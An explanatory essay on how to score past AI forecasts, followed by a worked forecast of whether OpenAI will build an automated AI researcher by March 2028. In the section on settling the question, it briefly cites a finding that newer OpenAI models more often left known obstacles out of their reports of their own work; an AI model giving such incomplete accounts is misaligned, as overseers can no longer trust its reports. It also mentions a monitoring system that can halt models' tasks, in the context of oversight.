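A forecaster should compare a new date with how similar past forecasts turned out. The famous early forecasts about AI and driverless cars mostly gave dates that were far too soon, while many recent forecasts of AI test scores have been too low. A correction that improves one group of forecasts would make the other worse, so the forecaster needs to know how people scored each record and what they left out.

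### Scoring a date or a range

The simplest way to score a forecast is by its error in years, the actual date minus the predicted one. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so their error was 30 years.

The ratio of actual to predicted duration is better than the error in years for comparing forecasts of different lengths. Being a year late is a small error in a 20-year forecast (a ratio of 1.05) but a large one in a six-month promise (a ratio of 3). Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast took 40 years to come true, a ratio of 4.

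Forecasts given as ranges need a different test, which is whether about 80% of outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% ranges will have six or fewer hits about 12% of the time. Anyone can also score well by giving very wide ranges, so between two forecasters with the same hit rate, the one with the narrower ranges is more useful.

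A forecast judged against a fixed deadline can score badly even when it is nearly right. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who thinks an event will probably happen by 7 July, when it actually happens on 14 July. They avoid this problem by fitting a curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every date.

### Forecasts that are still open

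Scoring only finished projects makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the longest delays are in projects that are still running.

Forecasts of distant events have the opposite problem. Suppose researchers expected ten milestones to arrive around 2040, and three have arrived by 2026. Those three forecasts were too late, but nobody can tell which forecasts were too early until 2040 has passed. Anyone who scores only the three milestones already reached would conclude that the researchers underestimated AI, even if the other seven take until 2060.

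A fair score includes every forecast made at a certain time, whether or not the event has happened. If researchers gave each of 32 milestones a 25% chance of arriving by today, they expected eight to arrive, which we can compare with the number that did. A forecaster who has ratios instead of probabilities can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, treating forecasts whose events haven't happened yet as unfinished cases.

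### Thinking machines and driverless cars

The table lists five well-known forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 4 |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1965 | 1985 | Not reached by 2026 | Over 3 |
| Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars (Sergey Brin of Google) | September 2012 | September 2017 | Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 | 1.6 |
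| A driverless car in commercial ride-hailing (Ford) | August 2016 | 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford was funding to build the system, shut down in 2022 | None |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis (Elon Musk) | April 2019 | End of 2020 | A small service began in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car | Over 3.6 |

If we count Ford's forecast as the longest delay, the median ratio is at least 3.6. That is probably far above the typical ratio, because people remember these forecasts for having failed. The last three also came from companies that had something to sell. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, most of which can't be scored yet.

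Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra, and in 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 1.9, 3.9 or 6.9, depending on which of these counts as the computer's own important discovery.

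### Todd's comparison of forecasters

The recent record is very different, with most groups underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were mostly the only group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd thinks that anyone who expected company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

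Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd is on the panel and includes his own answers. He expected AI systems to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but by his figures they had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

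Todd found that the forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians may need years to validate it, so strictly the forecast is unresolved, but AI systems have solved many other open problems since.

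Todd has an interest in evidence that nearly everyone was too cautious, because it makes his own March 2025 article look better. That article argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He does count his own misses, though. In his five scored LEAP forecasts, three outcomes fell within his ranges and two were far above them. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 26% of the time.

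The timing of the comparison also favours his conclusion, because he published it in October 2026 and several of the forecasts are for the end of the year. A record score can only rise, so a forecast of one can be proved too low before the year ends, but not too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which he thinks may be too high, also has no result yet.

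His rule for company leaders is a ratio between 1 and 3. The upper end may be too low, because someone looking back over 18 months will rarely see a three-year delay. For the goals OpenAI announced in October 2025, the rule gives a range of September 2026 to July 2028 for the research intern and March 2028 to January 2033 for the automated researcher. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time, but by its own measurements. The rule is less reliable for the second goal, because it is based on promises about the next six months and this goal was 29 months away.

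### What the forecasting panels got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions settled by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology. Both also did much better than educated members of the public. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, all of them short-term.

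In a more recent example, from late 2025, the median expert in LEAP expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The error is smaller than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

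In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings, and there were 255 days left in the year, so the experts' forecast implies a doubling every 216 days. This is close to the 207-day trend METR had published a year earlier, and much slower than later estimates of 89 to 129 days.

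The institute has less reason than Todd to want this result, because its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, is known for his research on superforecasters, who did no better than the experts here.

Other evaluations found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median answers with scores at the end of 2025. The table also includes the result for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

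| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |

Epoch AI considered the forecasts mostly good, except for Cybench. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an actual score of 66.3%, but a later correction to that score doubled the forecast's error. Three of the four forecasts were too low and one was too high, which is much weaker evidence of a general bias than Todd's examples are. These forecasters also predicted only about a year ahead.

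Someone checking past forecasts in 2023 might have found no bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at 32 milestones that AI researchers had dated in a 2016 survey, and judges that the researchers got the overall pace "just right". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a forecasting tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

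### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario *AI 2027*, which they had helped write, by its pace. The pace is the predicted time to reach a result divided by the actual time, the inverse of the ratio used above. For example, the scenario appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and predicted that leading companies would be worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months rather than two, so the pace on this measure was roughly 33%.

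Across all of the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. At 65%, events take 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as long as in the scenario. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% that becomes 32 to 49 months, or December 2027 to May 2029, and at 75% it becomes 28 to 43 months, or August 2027 to November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected takeoff somewhat later than the 65% calculation gives, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

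The grade depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories of prediction first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The grade also depends on which version of the forecast they used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

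The graders co-wrote *AI 2027*, so they had an obvious interest in a high grade. They chose a lower figure than they could have defended, which suggests that they were trying to be fair. But they also judged the scenario's descriptions of events and found most of them on pace, and those grades leave more room for generosity. For example, they rated a passage about AI agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs "fairly accurate", though they doubted that people used agents that way very much.

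Forecasters can also grade themselves harshly. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 2023 forecast by Jessica Taylor that AI might solve a particular word puzzle by 2025, but would probably still fail at "something nearby that's easy for humans". She could have looked for some puzzle that AI still failed to solve, but she marked the forecast false.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. He considers it one of the most accurate forecasts overall. People who dismissed it in 2025 as wildly aggressive were therefore further from the truth than the forecast was, at least about the first 18 months. These comparisons hardly test the acceleration it predicts for later.

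### Long-range dates that keep moving

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but we can check whether a group keeps moving its date in the same direction. If people expect to move their date earlier next year, they should move it now. So a well-informed group's date shouldn't drift steadily earlier or later, except that each year the milestone isn't reached should push it slightly later.

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which asks researchers who publish at leading conferences when there will be a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio.hu, gives the results of all four rounds. The table also includes the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and LEAP's forecast.

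| Survey | Milestone | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | As in 2016 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | As in 2016 | 2042 | 18 |
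| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Non-physical work, better than nine in ten professionals in every occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date moved 19 years earlier over eight years, so the forecast time remaining fell by 27 years. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. One large surprise is weak evidence that the date will keep moving earlier. The respondents also differ between rounds, so part of the change may come from who answered.

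Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by going back to people from the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. But researchers in the main 2019 survey expected some nearer milestones much sooner than the 2016 group had. For example, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034 instead of 2059.

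The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved decades earlier after 2020, reaching around 2031 at the end of 2024. Over the following year it moved later, to around 2033, so the predicted milestone was about a year further away at the end of that year than at the start.

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts more than several years of news. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance of reaching a milestone would hit 50%, and others for the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first wording gave timelines 57% shorter, so an answer of 50 years under the second wording corresponds to about 21 under the first. The choice of statistical method makes a smaller difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts first fit a curve to each person's answers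 and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. The 2016 answers give 2061 by one method and 2058 by another.

Definitions have a larger effect. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but of AI being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could also do every job, so the second date shouldn't be 56 years later. The gap was wider in 2023, when the second date was 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers may picture a working system when asked about tasks, and all the obstacles to replacing a surgeon when asked about occupations. Quoting only 2042 or only 2098 hides how much the respondents' forecasts depend on the definition.

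LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which its experts give an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057 or 2058. That is at least 15 years later than the AI Impacts date, even though LEAP's milestone should be easier to reach, since it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people. The definitions can't explain this difference, so it must come from who answered, when, and how the question was asked.

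We don't know which group's date is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio.hu reports that only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and that the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The results were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so forecasters should treat them as opinions from 2024.

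### Why plans run late and benchmark forecasts run slow

The students who finished their theses late and the experts who underestimated GPT-5.2 made opposite errors, but they were forecasting different things. A plan depends on one team finishing every step, so a single failure can delay it. A benchmark record reflects the best team's result, so it can rise even if other teams fail.

Suppose ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of reaching some score within a year. Any one of them will probably miss it, but if their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. Laboratories use similar methods, so the true figure is lower, but probably still far above 20%. A manager can therefore be right to expect their own laboratory to miss the score, even if an observer is right to expect that some laboratory will reach it.

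Forecasters also tend to extrapolate benchmark scores incorrectly. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A score can't keep doubling once it nears 100%, so it is better to extrapolate the *odds*, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. FrontierMath is a good test of this method. Its best score was 2% when the survey that Epoch AI checked began and 40.7% about a year later, at the end of 2025.

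- Adding the same number of points per month gives about 70% by September 2026.
- Multiplying the odds by the same factor per month gives about 90%, close to the actual 94%.
- Doing the same from 24%, which OpenAI's o3 scored shortly after the 2% figure, gives only 55%.

The second calculation did well, but in early 2026 nobody could have known that 2% was the better starting point. A forecast that reflected this uncertainty would have used both starting points and given a range of at least 55% to 90%. Extending the odds also assumes that the test's problems get harder at an even rate, and that errors in the answer key don't keep the top score below 100%.

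The two errors therefore need different corrections. For a plan, the forecaster multiplies the estimated duration by a factor based on how much similar past plans overran. For a benchmark, the forecaster extends the recent trend in odds or time horizons, gives some weight to the slower long-run trend, and leaves more room for a result above the central estimate than feels natural. Shortening a project's schedule because benchmark forecasters underestimated progress would make the planning error worse.

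Many questions about AI involve both kinds of forecast. To estimate when a company will let an AI system run its experiments without supervision, a forecaster can extend a benchmark trend to the date when a system first passes a suitable test. The forecaster then adds the time the company plans to take before relying on the system, and applies the uplift to that part because security reviews and new software can run late.

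## A complete forecast worked through

Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by 31 March 2028? The company set that goal at the end of October 2025, 29 months ahead. On 1 December 2026, 16 of those months remain. The forecast below combines published figures with assumptions made only for this example.

### A rule for settling the question

The rule suggested earlier requires a system to complete at least 10 of 20 month-long machine-learning projects, with no human help after a one-page brief. Outsiders choose the projects, and three outside reviewers judge them. OpenAI's goal allows supervision, so the forecast uses a looser version of the rule.

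"By 31 March 2028, OpenAI freezes an AI system that then completes at least 10 of 20 machine-learning projects, each of which would take an experienced researcher about a month. Outsiders choose the projects after the freeze and set a computing budget for each. A supervisor may spend up to four hours on a project, but may not write code or supply the main idea. Three outside reviewers read the full logs and publish their verdict by 30 September 2028. If no system passes, they repeat the test every three months with new projects. If OpenAI refuses access, the question is void."

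The reviewers need the logs because an agent's own account of its work may be incomplete. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports.

The judges have to be outsiders because OpenAI's own rating of a model's ability to improve AI is hard to check. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the safety report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, that had no external evaluator. It proposes replacing the red line with a METR time horizon of two months at 50% success. That would be simpler, but METR's tasks are tidier than research, so the time horizon is more useful here as a sign of progress than as the test.

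### An estimate from past programmes

The nine AI and robotics programmes from Deep Blue to Cyc had little or no help from AI, so we have to adjust for AI's speed-up before comparing them with OpenAI's. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic. If OpenAI worked at the old pace for 13 months and works 1.9 times as fast for the next 16, by the deadline it will have done 13 + 16 × 1.9 ≈ 43 months of work at the old pace, or 3.6 years. Three of the nine programmes took less than that (AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and the DARPA desert race), which gives a 33% chance of meeting the deadline. Any speed-up between 1.2 and 2.5 gives the same answer, because no programme took between 2.6 and 4.5 years.

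The start date is less certain. OpenAI was probably working towards this goal before announcing it. If the work began two years earlier, the three quick programmes no longer count, because they would all have finished by now. Of the other six, only AlphaFold would finish by the deadline, so the chance falls to 17%.

### An estimate from company targets

Todd's rule is that what company leaders promise takes one to three times as long as they say. The promise here was 29 months, so the rule puts arrival between March 2028 and January 2033. It doesn't give a probability of meeting the promised date, but if the range covers 80% of cases, with 10% on either side, the chance of arriving by March 2028 is 10%.

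That seems slightly too low, since OpenAI says it met its intern goal on schedule. The upper end may also be too early. The example therefore assumes a 20% chance that the goal is met by the promised date and a 20% chance that it takes more than three times as long. A log-normal curve through those two points has its median at √3 ≈ 1.7 times the promised duration, around the end of 2029. (The curve also gives a 2% chance of arrival before December 2026, which is small enough to ignore.)

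### An estimate from the remaining steps

In autumn 2026, people at OpenAI decided what needed doing and agents took on bounded pieces of the work, according to *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* in eWeek. To pass the test, a system would need to get through four more steps.

1. *Competence at every part of a project.* TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 43% for building research infrastructure, 58% for analysis and 69% for communication. If a project needed one task of each kind and they were independent, an agent would complete all three about 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.69 ≈ 17% of the time.
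2. *Staying on course for a month.* The system has to remember what it has learned and repair its mistakes before they spoil later experiments.
3. *Judgment.* OpenAI's researchers said that agents lack "research taste", as Infobae reports, and that some of their output needs close review before anyone scales it up. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.
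4. *Safety clearance.* OpenAI has to be willing to let the system run a long project. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI built to watch its models' tasks and stop them if necessary, before it expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose each of the first three steps has a median of 8 months of human-only time and a log-spread of 0.7. The earlier method for adding steps gives a median total of 28 months if the steps are independent and 24 if the same causes delay them all. This example uses a median of 26 months and a log-spread of 0.6. These are guesses, and no record exists of how long such steps take.

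A speed-up of 1.9 may be too high for OpenAI at present. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey of 101 of its research staff, in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep coding agents for three months. If output were proportional to headcount, the agents would multiply it by 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7. The same calculation for computing power gives 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4. But people judge such gains badly, as METR's trial showed, and the speed-up will probably grow, so 1.9 is a reasonable average for the next 16 months.

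Pauses slow progress toward the milestone. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, about 20% of a four-month period, but research didn't stop. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only OpenAI's reinforcement learning. The example assumes that future pauses will reduce working time by 10%.

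The forecast allows two months for safety clearance, with no speed-up, although clearance could take longer. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. GPT-6.2 Astra is already at High, the level below Critical, for self-improvement.

That leaves 14 months of research before the deadline, in which the company can do 14 × 1.9 × 0.9 ≈ 23.9 months of human-only work. The chance that this is enough depends on how far it is below the median of 26:

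ln(23.9 / 26) / 0.6 ≈ −0.14 standard deviations

On a bell curve, this gives a probability of about 45%. The example also assumes a 10% chance that some step needs an idea nobody will find, which lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 45% ≈ 40%.

### Combining the estimates

The plan gets half the weight because it is the only estimate that takes into account what AI systems could do in 2026. The other two get a quarter each. These weights are assumptions too. The weighted average is 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 33% + 0.25 × 20% ≈ 33%.

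The alternative is to average the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. The three log-odds are −0.40, −0.69 and −1.39, and their weighted average is −0.72, which also gives 33%. The two methods give the same result because the estimates are fairly close together.

The two averages disagree when one estimate is extreme. Davidson's model with X = 300 gives about a 0.36% chance of AGI in the next 16 months. AGI is a harder goal, but suppose a forecaster used that figure instead of the 33% from past programmes. Averaging the probabilities would then give 25%, and averaging the log-odds would give 12%. Averaging log-odds treats a tiny probability as strong evidence. That makes sense if the probability comes from somebody who knows something the others don't, but Davidson's figure is tiny because his method ignores the state of AI.

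Averaging log-odds has worked better on forecasts by people. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. They averaged the log-odds and multiplied the result by a constant, which pushes the answer away from 50%. This scored better than several common methods, including the plain average. The push helps because each person has only part of the available information and is therefore too cautious. With a multiplier of 1.5, the 33% here would become 25%.

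The three estimates for OpenAI don't come from separate people with separate information. They are alternative models built by one forecaster from overlapping evidence, and the weights say how far to trust each. Averaging the probabilities suits that case better, and it can be done for every date:

| By the end of | Past programmes | Company targets | Remaining steps | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
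| March 2028 | 33% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 2028 | 44% | 34% | 68% | 53% |
| 2029 | 44% | 50% | 83% | 65% |
| 2030 | 56% | 63% | 87% | 73% |
| 2032 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| 2036 | 67% | 93% | 90% | 85% |

The forecast is therefore a 33% chance of reaching the goal by the deadline, with a median date of October 2028. The 80% range starts in August 2027 and has no end date, because there is a 13% chance the goal is never reached. Anyone who needs a late date for planning could use spring 2032, when the chance of having reached the goal rises to 80%.

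Some well-informed people would call this forecast too slow. Lifland's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and such a system would easily pass the test. Adding the group's view as a fourth estimate, at an assumed 70% and with a quarter of the total weight, would raise the forecast to 43%. The original forecast is lower than the group's largely because half of its weight is on old programmes and company promises, neither of which reflects how much AI improved in 2026.

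### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one input at a time and recalculates the chance of success by March 2028.

| Input | Value used | Basis | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only time for the three research steps | 26 months | Assumption | 52 or 13 months | 18% or 51% |
| Log-spread of that time | 0.6 | Assumption | 0.4 or 0.9 | 32% or 34% |
| Speed-up | 1.9 | Sourced for Anthropic (METR), assumed for OpenAI | 1.3 or 2.8 | 23% or 47% |
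| Working time lost to pauses | 10% | Assumption, based on OpenAI's 2026 pauses | 30% or none | 26% or 37% |
| Safety clearance | 2 months | Assumption | 5 months or none | 27% or 37% |
| Chance that a step proves impossible | 10% | Assumption | 30% or none | 29% or 36% |
| Start of OpenAI's programme | October 2025 | Sourced date of the announcement | October 2023 | 29% |
| Company goals met on time | 20% | Assumption, based on Todd's rule | 10% or 40% | 31% or 38% |
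| Weights on plan, programmes and targets | 50%, 25%, 25% | Assumption | Equal, or all on the plan | 31% or 40% |

The result depends most on the human-only time for the remaining steps. It differs by 33 percentage points between halving and doubling that time, and a factor of two is a modest error for a number that nobody has measured. The speed-up matters second most, with a range of 24 points. Arguing about the weights is much less useful, although forecasters often spend a lot of time on it.

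Changing who decides whether the goal has been met could affect the forecast as much as any number in the table. The chance that OpenAI announces by March 2028 that it has met its goal is probably nearer 70%. That is also a guess, but the company judged the intern goal by its own measurements, and The Information reported the 2028 goal as systems that can do "more advanced AI research", a description that many results could fit.

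### What to watch in 2027

A forecaster can update with *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are now 1 to 2. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the goal will be met on time, divided by the probability of seeing it if the goal won't be.

The best regular evidence is OpenAI's success rate for unaided work on tasks that take a person four to eight hours. It was 35% in October 2026, and at the recent pace it would reach about 60% in June 2027. With assumed probabilities for each result, the update looks like this:

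| Success rate in June 2027 | Probability if the goal will be met | Probability if it won't | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 45% to 60% | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| Under 45% | 15% | 40% | 16% |

If the rate is 60% or more, for example, the odds become 1/2 × 60/30 = 1, a probability of 50%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the new forecasts should average 33%, the same as the current forecast, and they do. A forecaster who expects a higher average should raise the forecast now.

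Other observations should also change it, by roughly these amounts:

- *A measured speed-up at OpenAI.* An outside estimate of 2.8 would raise the forecast to 47%, and one of 1.3 would lower it to 23%.
- *A two-month time horizon.* At a doubling every 4 months from 16 hours in April 2026, METR would measure one around the start of October 2027. Seeing it by June would justify about 45%.
- *Credit for ideas.* Researchers who work on later training and safety credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6.2 Astra. If they start crediting agents, 40% would be reasonable.
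- *A Critical rating for self-improvement.* One sign of that level is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which should pass the test. If outsiders confirmed the rating, the forecast should rise to about 60%, with the rest of the doubt mostly about how long the required safeguards would take. OpenAI's word alone would justify perhaps 45%.
- *A long halt.* Six months without frontier research would lower the forecast to 20%. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry slows down, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports.

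Continued progress at the usual pace shouldn't change the forecast much. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's estimate since late 2024. The forecast already assumes another year of progress at roughly these rates.

The forecaster shouldn't apply all these changes one after another. A better AI model would raise the success rate, the time horizon and the speed-up together, so counting each in full would use the same evidence three times. It is safer to put the new measurements into the forecasting model and recalculate.

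The forecast should also fall as time passes without a success. The combined forecast gives a 33% chance of success by the deadline and a 23% chance by 1 December 2027, four months earlier. If the reviewers have been running their tests and no system has passed by 1 December, the chance of success in the last four months would be (33 − 23) / (100 − 23), or about 13%.
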